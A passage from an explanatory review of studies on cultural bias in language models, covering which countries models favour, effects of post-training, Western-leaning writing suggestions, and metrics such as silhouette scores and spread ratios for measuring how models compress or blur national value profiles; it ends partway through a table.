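Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with more speakers. Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than their share of the correct answers would predict, while Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua appeared less often. Australia and New Zealand were also under-represented in English, so the models do not always represent Western countries well.

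This test could only detect a lean towards the United States or towards countries where the language is spoken. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) let models choose the country. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from family values to film industries, and translated them into 24 languages. They gave each question to eight models and told them to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. Another model then identified the countries in each reply, and was right in 98 percent of the 264 cases the researchers checked by hand.

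The models mostly chose countries where the language of the prompt is official. Such countries made up 43 percent of the possible total for Cohere's Command R and 78 percent for GPT-4o mini, with the other six models in between. The share was highest for languages with little text online, such as Assamese (83 percent), and lowest for English (31 percent). The models also named a wider range of countries when prompted in languages with more text online.

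With these home countries left out, the eight models mentioned Japan about 13,300 times, the United States about 9,500 times, India and China about 3,900 times each, and Egypt about 1,300 times. Five models mentioned Japan most, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned them equally often. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

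Choosing Japan as an example doesn't imply Japanese values, since a writer with Western views might pick it because it seems interesting or distinctive. But the result does show that "Western" is a poor description of the places models bring up, even if it fits many of their answers to value questions. Someone who asks about traditional dances and repeatedly gets Japanese examples may learn less about the rest of the world, but no one measured this effect.

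### Before and after post-training

Both teams also tested whether the lean is already present in a base model, which has learned from raw text but has not had post-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open models before and after post-training, using English questions only. The table shows the average number of mentions across the 1,320 questions.

| Country | Base models | After post-training |
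|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| Mexico | 34 | 14 |
| Russia | 26 | 3 |

After post-training, the models named more countries in total (149 on average, up from 116), but a few countries made up a larger share of the mentions. Mentions of Japan more than doubled, while mentions of the United States rose by only about 15 percent. The increase for China came from the three Chinese Qwen models.

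The developer of the OLMo models publishes versions from the middle of post-training, so changes can be traced to particular stages. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good replies. At this stage, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 in OLMo-3 7B, and mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 in the older OLMo-2 7B. Later stages reversed little of this. Fine-tuning seems to concentrate the answers on a few countries, but which country gains most varies between models.

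These comparisons are imperfect because the base models needed a different prompt. Base models continue text instead of following instructions, so the researchers showed them worked examples that named two countries, and discarded replies that just repeated those countries. On average, 243 of a base model's replies yielded no usable country, compared with 13 after post-training. When the researchers gave the same worked examples to three post-trained OLMo models, the models still favoured Japan and the United States, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the change.

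Mor-Lan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving both kinds of model the same three worked examples, none of which involved a country. In every model family they tested, post-training increased both the share of American answers and the number of answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). Much of the change may therefore come from models listing more answers and repeatedly adding the United States as the extra one. Listing more answers also made the models treat countries that share a language more evenly.

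### Recipes and essays

People sometimes ask a model to create something for another culture. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compared how eight open models and human cooks adapted dishes to other countries' cuisines. The human recipes covered 500 dishes and 130 countries. The study measured how much the wording of each adaptation differed from that of the original recipes, and whether the difference grew with the cultural distance between the two countries. One measure of cultural distance was how far apart the countries are on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

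Human adaptations departed further from the original recipe as cultural distance grew, but the models' adaptations generally did not. Most models did match the human pattern on the simplest measure, the share of words added or removed. In the example behind the title, human cooks combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients in their couscous, while the model used mostly Jamaican ones and kept little of the original.

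In that example, the model exaggerated the cuisine's character rather than making it Western. More broadly, the models did not make larger changes when the two cultures differed more. Such errors in recipes probably matter little in practice. The researchers analysed text and did not have anyone cook the recipes or judge whether they were authentic.

The best evidence of effects on people comes from an experiment with an older model. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on four topics: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The experiment randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to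 receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with one key or ignore by typing on.

The suggestions clearly favored Western culture. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure suggested to an Indian writer was Western in all but one case, and no Indian writer chose the first figure suggested.

The researchers measured how similar the essays were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a small to moderate effect (*d* = 0.44). To see which group's writing moved more towards the other's, they compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unassisted American ones (*d* = 0.22)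 and, to a lesser extent, American essays closer to unassisted Indian ones (*d* = 0.12), but both effects are small.

A simple classifier trained to tell whether an essay's author was Indian or American also became less accurate when the writers had suggestions, falling from 90.6 to 83.5 percent overall and from 82.9 to 60 percent on the leave emails. That 60 percent is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55 percent of the assisted emails. These emails had no festivals or foods to reveal the writer's nationality, so the suggestions seem to have changed style as well as subject matter. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

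Essays written with suggestions can lose cultural detail. One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. Another, who had suggestions, called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

The evidence that people's choices changed was much weaker. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without. Almost the same share wrote about Christmas, 13.9 percent with suggestions and 12.5 percent without. Of those with suggestions, 44 percent chose Indian public figures, compared with 54 percent of those without, but the groups are too small for this difference to mean much.

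The similarity results are also less certain than their tiny *p*-values suggest. The researchers treated thousands of essay pairs as independent, but the pairs came from only 118 people. Indians also took more of their text from the model (53 percent, against 42 percent for Americans), which could by itself explain why their writing moved further. Agarwal and colleagues count this heavier use as part of the effect, since people in India would presumably also rely more on such tools in real life.

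They also conclude that Americans benefited more, but this depends on how benefit is measured. Indians gained less speed per accepted suggestion, partly because they accepted more suggestions. The time they took fell by 35 percent, compared with 30 percent for Americans, and the difference in time saved was not statistically significant.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a Western-leaning writing tool can make Indian writing more American while someone is using it. It could not test the wider harms that the researchers fear, such as loss of cultural identity or feelings of cultural inferiority, because these would take months or years to appear and each participant wrote only four short texts.

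## How is overlap between cultures detected on a value map?

Researchers detect overlap by comparing the distances between countries in the same cultural zone with the distances between countries in different zones. Those who study language models have not settled on a formula for this comparison, and some of their measures can't detect overlap.

### An example with six countries

Suppose a survey places six countries on a single axis, two in each of three zones. One model describes the same countries but halves every value. Another model halves the distances between the centres of the zones but triples each country's distance from its zone's centre, from 0.1 to 0.3.

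| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Shrunk map | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blurred map | −0.85 | −0.25 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The letters stand for the zones. Both models make the countries more alike overall than they are in the survey. On the shrunk map, the three zones are still easy to see. On the blurred map, A2 is 0.05 from B1 but 0.6 from A1, the other country in its zone, so someone who saw only the positions would not guess that A1 and A2 belong together.

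### Spread ratio

The simplest measure compares how widely the countries are scattered:

- spread ratio = standard deviation across countries in the model's answers ÷ standard deviation across countries in the survey

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.90 in the survey, 0.45 on the shrunk map and 0.54 on the blurred map, so the spread ratios are 0.50 and 0.60. The blurred map scores better even though its zones have merged and the shrunk map's have not, so a low ratio is evidence of compression but not of overlap.

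The ratio also does not measure whether each country is in the right place. If a model gave Jordan's answers for Sweden and Sweden's for Jordan, the ratio would still be 1. Random variation in a model's answers adds to the spread, so a noisy model can look less compressed than it is.

In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) calculated a spread ratio for six open models that newer ones have since replaced. They had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as men and women of different ages from nine countries, in English and in Chinese. For both the models and people, they averaged the standard deviations over Hofstede's six dimensions, then divided one average by the other. The ratios ranged from 0.15 to 0.67.

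An average like this can hide large differences between dimensions. The highest ratio, 0.67, came from Llama 2 7B prompted in Chinese. Its spread was 91 percent of the human spread on individualism but 20 percent on uncertainty avoidance. A separate ratio for each axis or question would have shown this difference.

The two standard deviations must also be in the same units. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) studied five small, now obsolete models by comparing the probabilities they gave to pairs of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". A model's score for each country and topic was the difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over several wordings.

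The variance of these scores across countries averaged between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the World Values Survey. This makes their standard deviation roughly 0.22 to 0.53 times the survey's. But the scores are differences between log-probabilities, not positions on the survey's scale, so the low ratios may partly reflect the change of units.

### Changes in pairwise distance

A more detailed method looks at every pair of countries:

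- change for countries *i* and *j* = their distance in the model's answers − their distance in the survey

The results fill a matrix with one row and one column for each country. On the shrunk map, every change is negative. On the blurred map, the distance between A1 and A2 rises by 0.4 and the distance between A2 and B1 falls by 0.85. Overlap appears in the matrix as increases within zones combined with decreases between them.

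Subtracting the model's distance from the survey's can mislead, because shrinking a map evenly reduces long distances more than short ones. On the shrunk map, A1 and C2 are 1.2 closer together than in the survey, while A1 and A2 are only 0.1 closer. Dividing the model's distance by the survey's avoids this problem. The ratio is 0.5 for every pair on the shrunk map, but on the blurred map it ranges from 0.06 for A2 and B1 to 3 for A1 and A2.

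Unlike a single number, the matrix shows which countries have moved closer together. But the 107 countries and territories on Tao and colleagues' map form 5,671 pairs, so a researcher still needs a way to summarise them. The matrix also does not detect a shift shared by all countries.

### Silhouette score

The silhouette score summarises the comparison for each country:

- *a* = its average distance to the other countries in its own zone
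- *b* = its average distance to the countries in the nearest other zone
- silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when a country is much nearer to its own zone than to any other, and negative when another zone is nearer. The score for the whole map is the average of all the countries' scores.

For A2 in the survey, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1.0, so its silhouette is 0.8. On the shrunk map, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, and the silhouette is still 0.8. On the blurred map, *a* rises to 0.6 and *b* falls to 0.3, so the silhouette drops to −0.5. The silhouette therefore detects the fault that the spread ratio missed.

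The silhouette score does not detect the compression that the spread ratio showed. A model could squeeze every country into a tiny area without changing any silhouette, because *a* and *b* would shrink by the same factor. The score also does not reflect the order of the zones, so every silhouette would stay the same if a model exchanged the positions of zones A and C.

De Benedictis and colleagues found that the zones overlap somewhat even in survey data, so a low silhouette does not by itself show that a model is at fault. The fair comparison is between the model's silhouette and the survey's. Silhouettes also depend on which countries are included. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* had complete data for only 88 countries, mainly because several European countries lacked answers to some questions. Having fewer European countries on the map can change the silhouettes of the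 rest even if no answers change.

Zhong and colleagues devised a version that is sensitive to both faults. It divides *b* − *a* by the country's average distance to all the others in human data. Because the divisor comes from human data, it stays the same when the model's map shrinks. They used this version to compare sets of answers, such as a model's answers in English and in Chinese, but it can be adapted to zones. A2 would then score 0.63 in the survey, 0.31 on the shrunk map and −0.23 on the blurred map. However, a fall from 0.63 to 0.31 could come from compression, partial mixing of the zones or both.

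In the paper's results, the choice of formula changed the ranking of the models. By the ordinary silhouette, switching from English to Chinese separated the answers of Llama 2 13B (0.53) more clearly than those of Llama 2 7B (0.42). By the human-referenced version, the change was much larger in the 7B model (1.36, against 0.58 in the 13B model). The 7B model's answers moved further but were also more scattered, and scatter lowers the ordinary silhouette score.

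### Davies–Bouldin index

This index compares the scatter of zones with the distance between their centres. For two zones:

- Davies–Bouldin value = (average distance from the centre in one zone + the same average in the other) ÷ distance between the two centres

The index for the whole map is the average of each zone's highest value with any other zone. Lower is better, and Zhong and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign of poor separation. In the survey, the index is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or 0.18. It is the same on the shrunk map and rises to 1.09 on the blurred one.

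Like the silhouette, the index can't detect uniform shrinking. It also uses centres and averages, so it doesn't show where individual countries lie. A long, thin zone counts as widely scattered even if no country from another zone is near it, and one country that has crossed into another zone may hardly affect the result.

### Adjusted Rand index

Both of those measures take the zones as given. A different approach is to let an algorithm sort the countries into groups using only the model's answers, then compare these groups with the zones or with groups found in the survey. The adjusted Rand index measures the agreement by counting pairs of countries:

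- *T* = all pairs of countries
- *P* = pairs that share a group in the survey
- *Q* = pairs that share a group in the model's answers
- *N* = pairs that share a group in both
- agreement expected by chance, *E* = *P* × *Q* ÷ *T*
- adjusted Rand index = (*N* − *E*) ÷ ((*P* + *Q*) ÷ 2 − *E*)

An index of 1 means that the groups are identical. Random grouping gives an average of 0, and values slightly below 0 are possible.

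K-means, a common sorting algorithm, forms a chosen number of groups and keeps each country as close as possible to the centre of its group. With three groups, it recovers the three zones on the shrunk map, and the index is 1. On the blurred map, it puts A1 alone, A2 with B1, and B2 with both countries of zone C. The mirror image of this grouping fits equally well and has the same index. Of the 15 pairs of countries, 3 share a zone in the survey and 4 share a group on the blurred map, but only one pair, C1 and C2, is together in both. Chance would produce 0.8 such pairs on average, so the index is 0.2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.07.

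Meijer and colleagues applied this method to country profiles taken from models. They grouped 55 countries by their answers to 19 moral questions from the World Values Survey, choosing the number of groups that gave the highest silhouette score, and then formed the same number of groups from each model's scores. The index was between −0.07 and 0.03 for four of the five models and 0.29 for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.

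Qwen's index of 0.29 depended on the questions used. It fell to −0.01 when Meijer and colleagues used only the topics on which countries disagree most, and it was −0.02 with eight moral questions from a Pew survey. A single index, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can tell cultures apart.

The survey groups in this study are also flawed because the researchers replaced missing answers with zero, on a scale from 1 to 10, before averaging. This would make countries where many people declined to answer seem to condemn everything more strongly than they do, and could have put some of them in the wrong group.

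The practice is unsettled. In a follow-up study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues describe using the adjusted Rand index to compare groups of countries, but in their results section they group models instead. *EthosGPT* (2025) does start from Inglehart and Welzel's regions. It has a model answer ten survey questions as an average person from each country, which produces the kind of data needed to calculate a silhouette score.

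### Rank correlation of distances

Sorting countries into groups discards a lot of information, because a country is either in a group or not. Comparing the distances between countries avoids this. A researcher lists the distance between every pair of countries in the survey and in the model's answers, ranks each list from shortest to longest, and correlates the ranks. The correlation is 1 if the model puts all the distances in the same order as the survey.

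The shrunk map has a correlation of 1 because halving every distance leaves their order unchanged. The blurred map has a correlation of 0.47. Its zones have merged, but the countries of zone A are still mostly far from those of zone C, and these distances keep the correlation well above zero. A moderate positive correlation can therefore occur even when neighbouring zones overlap severely.

An ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the evidence for such a correlation because it treats the pairs of countries as independent. The 43 countries form 903 pairs, but each country appears in 42 of them.

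A permutation test solves this problem. The researcher shuffles the country names in one of the two matrices, moving each country's row and column together, and recalculates the correlation. After many shuffles, the *p*-value is the share of shuffles that gave a correlation at least as high as the real one. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses this test to compare human and model data on personality traits, but with an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation. The real correlation was 0.765, while the shuffled ones centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037.

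A significant result shows that the model's distances between countries correlate with the survey's, but not that the model contains much information about values. Neighbouring countries often have similar values, so distances based only on location would also correlate positively with the survey's.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used rank correlation to compare the distances between countries inside three open models with the distances between them in the World Values Survey. A model represents the text of a prompt as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers just before each answer began, averaged them over many everyday situations set in the same country, and measured the distances between the country averages. For the 43 countries that the survey covers, the correlation was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 3.5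 27B.

These values are close to the blurred map's 0.47, so they don't show whether the zones are distinct inside the models. They also describe the models' internal states rather than their answers. A model could represent two countries differently and still give the same answer for both.

In the same study, Arif and colleagues define a country's distinctness as its average distance from all the others, calculated from how much naming it changes the model's internal state. They then told the models something false about a country's customs, such as that Indonesians open gifts as soon as they receive them. Qwen more often gave the true custom despite the false claim for countries it represented more distinctly (a correlation of 0.68 across 75 countries). The relationship was weaker in Llama and Gemma and mostly limited to their middle layers. These results suggest that overlap may make a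 model easier to mislead about a country, though they don't prove that a lack of distinctness causes the errors.

### Compression without overlap, and overlap without compression

Here is how the measures rate the three versions of the example:

| Measure | Survey | Shrunk map | Blurred map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Silhouette of A2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Average silhouette | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.24 |
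| Davies–Bouldin index (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

The spread ratio is the only measure that detects the even shrinking, but it misses the merging of the zones, which the other measures detect. Zones can overlap without any compression. If the model behind the blurred map exaggerated all its values by about two-thirds, the spread ratio would return to 1, but A2's silhouette would remain at −0.5. Reporting both the spread ratio and silhouettes, with the survey's own silhouette as a baseline, would distinguish compression from overlap.

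### Overlap that comes from flattening

Many claims about overlap are based on a two-dimensional value map, which can make countries look closer than they are. Two countries can appear at the same point on the map even if their answers differ greatly on something the axes don't capture.

This could easily happen on the Inglehart–Welzel map, whose two axes leave out about 29 percent of the variation between countries on the ten questions. Projecting the ten answers onto two axes can shorten the distances between countries but can't lengthen them unless the axes are then stretched. A clear gap on the map therefore reflects a real difference, but two countries at the same point may still differ. Calculating silhouettes from the ten standardised answers, and using the map only as an illustration, avoids this problem.

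The axes can also hide differences in a model's answers because they follow the directions in which human populations differ most. If the model's answers for two countries differ in some other direction, most of that difference does not appear on the map.

Maps built separately are also hard to compare because one may be a rotated or shifted copy of the other. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) uses Procrustes analysis to compare maps of 19 values, rather than countries, from human and model data. This method moves and turns one map until it fits the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain. Some versions also rescale the maps, which a study of compression would have to avoid because rescaling would remove the difference it is meant to measure.

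### UniVaR and the trouble with UMAP

Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are popular for drawing data with hundreds of dimensions. Both are designed to keep each point next to its nearest neighbours, which distorts the rest of the picture. Points that appear side by side are often similar, but judging overlap also requires the width of each cluster and the size of the gaps between clusters, which are unreliable and can change with the settings.

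The best-known map of this kind comes from Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*. It uses text written by models rather than survey answers. The researchers started with 87 values and produced 4,296 questions about them, such as whether to work overtime or delegate tasks. Paraphrases brought the total to 21,480 questions, which they translated into 25 languages. They translated the models' answers back into English so that the language of an answer would not reveal where it came from.

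The researchers trained a network called UniVaR, which turns a question–answer pair into a list of numbers, on about a million pairs from eight models. Training moved the lists closer together when the answers came from the same model in the same language, and pushed other lists apart. To make the map, the researchers ran new questions through 15 models and plotted the results with UMAP.

UniVaR seems to capture something about values. From a single question and answer, a simple classifier using its numbers picked the right combination of model and language, out of 127, 20 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best general-purpose text representation and 0.8 percent for guessing. On questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code, its accuracy fell to about 2.6 percent, so writing style explains little of the result.

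On the map, answers in Chinese, Japanese and Korean lie near one another, as do those in German, French and Spanish, and those in Arabic, Indonesian and Malay. Answers in English lie some way from those in the other Western European languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues compare their map with the 2023 Inglehart–Welzel map and point out that English-speaking countries have their own zone there too. For Aya and JAIS, two models trained on large amounts of translated text, answers in different languages lie close together, which is the closest result to overlap in the study.

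The neighbours on this map are more believable than the distances between points. The claim that English is "relatively far" from French is based on a gap in a UMAP plot, and the comparison with the Inglehart–Welzel map was made by eye. A rank correlation between UniVaR's original distances and survey distances would be a stronger test. The training also pushed apart answers from different models and languages, so some separation would have appeared whatever values the models expressed.

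UniVaR maps languages rather than nations, so Spain, Mexico and Argentina share a single Spanish region. The researchers did not ask the models to describe particular countries, so the map can't show whether a model confuses one country's values with another's.

### Zones that depend on the analyst

A score that uses zones is only as reliable as the zones, and those on the Inglehart–Welzel map are partly hand-drawn. Other schemes divide the world differently, and accounts of the same scheme can differ. For example, the political scientist Samuel Huntington divided the world into civilisations in 1996. *Measuring the Machine* lists eight civilisations in his scheme, while *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) lists nine, including a Buddhist one.

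*Clash of Languages* tests whether a model's position on political topics depends on the language of the prompt. Eleven models wrote passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, arguing for a position on each topic, arguing against it and writing neutrally. The researchers then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two sides, which gave each language a profile of 14 numbers, one for each topic.

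Amayuelas and colleagues found clusters of languages with similar profiles, but the clusters cut across Huntington's civilisations. The most similar pairs were Spanish and Russian (a correlation of 0.67), German and Portuguese (0.57), Hindi and Swahili (0.50), and Greek and Chinese (0.39). The researchers note that this list changes with the choice of topics. It also depends on how they assigned languages to civilisations, since German and Portuguese belong to different ones only if Portuguese stands for Brazil rather than Portugal.

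To see how much such decisions affected the result, they repeated the comparison in 330 defensible ways. The adjusted Rand index ranged from −0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.03. Huntington's standard scheme gave 0.02, and fewer than 5 percent of the analyses gave more than 0.2. A researcher who ran only one of these analyses could have reported either no agreement or a modest amount.

The low median doesn't prove that models ignore cultural boundaries, because the index depends on a small number of pairs. Sixteen languages form only 120 pairs, and the Japanese, Hindu and African civilisations have one language each. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that they can't distinguish the agreement from chance. They also didn't ask the models to describe any country, so the result doesn't measure overlap between national value profiles. Their method is still useful here, because repeating an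 analysis with different zones, questions and algorithms shows whether a finding of overlap depends on the analyst's choices.

### Countries as points and people as clouds

People within a country are spread widely around its point on a value map. If two countries' averages on a ten-point question differ by 1 point, and answers within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the two distributions share about 80 percent of their area. A plot of individuals would show two groups of points that almost coincide, even though the survey is accurate and the countries differ.

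Researchers therefore need to compare the same kind of data from the model and the survey. If they have a model play many different people from each country, they should compare the spread of those simulated people with the spread of individual survey respondents. If they have only national averages from the model, they should compare these with national averages from the survey. Comparing simulated people with national survey averages would make almost any model seem to exaggerate the overlap between cultures.

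The opposite error is also possible, because simulated people are often too alike. To check for this, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) divides the standard deviation of the model's simulated respondents by that of real ones for each question. This ratio is similar to the spread ratio but measures variation among respondents rather than countries. A low value means the simulated people agree too much with one another, whatever the distance between their countries.

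This kind of uniformity can hide compression. Suppose a model halves the gap between the two countries' averages to 0.5 points, but its answers vary so little that the standard deviation within each country is only 0.2. The two distributions would share about 21 percent of their area instead of 80 percent, so the countries would look much more distinct on a plot than they do in the survey, even though their averages are closer.

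## How far do models pull national profiles together?

Three studies from 2026 reached different results. In the first, leading models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behaviour, and the differences between societies were less than half as large as in a survey. In the second, models placed 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and most of the differences between countries were nearly as large as they really are. In the third, a model answered moral questions in many languages, and its answers put WEIRD countries closer to the rest of the world but no closer to one another. The studies differ in their subjects, prompts and models, and the researchers tested only some of the possible reasons for the conflicting results.

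### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park.

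In each prompt, the researchers named a society and asked for the average rating its people would give, with up to two decimal places. They asked five times about every scenario in every society and averaged the replies. They tested GPT-5 first, and it understated the differences between societies. Before testing the other three models, they publicly registered the prediction that these would do the same, and all three did.

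| Model | Spread ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Spread within a society, model ÷ survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.51 |

The first two columns of figures compare societies on one scenario at a time, and the last two compare scenarios within one society. The models predicted fairly well which behaviours people in a given society accept. On average, they came closer to a society's mean ratings than 46 to 82 percent of its own respondents did, depending on the model. They were much worse at predicting which societies accept a given behaviour more than others.

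The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios by 33 to 58 percent (last column). This rules out the explanation that they always stayed near the middle of the scale, which would have shrunk the differences between scenarios as well as those between societies.

Sampling error in the survey explains only a little of the compression. A typical average is based on 54 ratings, and chance variation in such small samples makes societies look more different than they are. Correcting for this raised the spread ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54, and a similar correction raised the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40.

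The choice of participants is a more serious concern. About 70 percent were students, and the 125 survey sites recruited participants in different ways. If the sites attracted different kinds of people, some of the differences between countries would come from recruitment, and the correction for chance would not remove them. Two checks suggest this is not the main problem. On three other values, including belief in God, the survey's national averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students, its answers still correlated at only 0.30 with the students' ratings.

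Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were most accurate on behaviours that survey participants tended to call vulgar. Across the 15 behaviours, the share of answers calling a behaviour vulgar correlated at 0.88 with the models' average accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, but they call this explanation provisional because it rests on so few behaviours.

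### Other scales, other languages and no society

Changing the prompt did not remove the compression. For 30 of the scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and, separately, asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was, without mentioning respondents. The new scale barely changed the spread ratios. The direct question raised them by 0.05 to 0.13, to at most 0.55.

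The choice of societies and scenarios mattered more. On a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios that an older survey had also covered, the ratios were between 0.53 and 0.68. A figure such as "less than half" therefore depends on which societies and scenarios are included.

The researchers then asked about 16 societies in their local languages, using the survey's own translations. The spread ratios rose from 0.41–0.47 in English to 0.58–0.82, and the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12.

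Wider differences are an improvement only if they match the real ones. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. They measured how much of the surveyed differences each model recovered, where 1 means all of them. When each country's questions were in its own language, Claude's spread ratio nearly doubled, from 0.41 to 0.80, but its recovery barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. Nearly all the added variation therefore did not match the surveyed differences. Recovery improved in two of the four models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but neither gain was larger than its standard error.

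Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation differences can't explain why their ratings differ. The models' recovery was between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so none of them reproduced the surveyed difference in either language. Their cultural resolution, the smallest real difference between two cultures that they can reproduce in the right direction, was too coarse for this pair.

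When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These default answers matched the survey responses of real Americans less closely, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 surveyed societies.

### Forty countries on the value map

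Daryani and colleagues found much less compression when their four models estimated how people in 40 countries would answer the Inglehart–Welzel questions. The table shows each model's average distance from the countries' latest surveyed positions and its spread ratio on each axis, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Average error | Spread ratio, traditional to secular-rational | Spread ratio, survival to self-expression |
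|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 1.09 (0.98–1.23) | 0.97 (0.88–1.06) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.65 (0.59–0.73) | 0.889 (0.801–0.999) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 1.02 (0.90–1.17) | 0.91 (0.81–1.04) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) | 0.77 (0.67–0.93) |

Only three of the eight intervals lie entirely below 1, and one of these is marginal. When the prompt also named the survey year, Claude's ratio on the survival axis rose to 0.95, with an interval that includes 1, and Gemini's ratio on the traditional axis became 1.11 (1.01–1.23), a slight exaggeration of the real differences. Compression is clear only for Claude on the traditional axis and Qwen on the survival axis.

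These ratios may slightly understate how much the models shrink national differences, because random errors add to the spread. A model that kept every difference at full size but made random errors as large as Gemini's would have a ratio of about 1.07. A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that the cultural zones stayed distinct, and Daryani and colleagues did not calculate silhouettes or compare the zones in any other way.

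The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of this map, so the models, with errors of 0.15 to 0.24 units, placed most countries in roughly the right area. Some of the error was a shift shared by many countries: three models placed countries too far towards self-expression, by an average of 0.04 to 0.12 units, while Gemini showed no such shift. This is a mild form of the Western lean in default answers, but a shared shift doesn't bring countries closer together.

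Averaged over the four models, the errors were smallest for Iran (0.09), Brazil (0.10), Kyrgyzstan (0.10) and Russia (0.10). They were largest for Thailand (0.40), South Korea (0.35), Japan (0.34), Taiwan (0.31) and Egypt (0.30). Egypt's surveyed position is uncertain because its survey data lack usable answers on God, abortion and homosexuality.

The errors in East and Southeast Asia are harder to explain. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found across 59 countries that models simulate people in richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan fit that description. Daryani and colleagues also point out that most of the badly placed countries have languages with a lot of text online, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to be the whole reason.

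In the everyday-norms study, the models also made smaller errors for more developed societies. But most or all of this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. Wealth may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model has learned about a country.

### Placements that lag behind the surveys

Daryani and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether models know how countries have changed since about 1999. Four countries had barely moved in that time. For each of the other 36, the researchers took the position the model gave the country when not given a year, and looked for the survey wave that best matched it.

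| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Countries for which the latest survey matched best |
|---|---|---|
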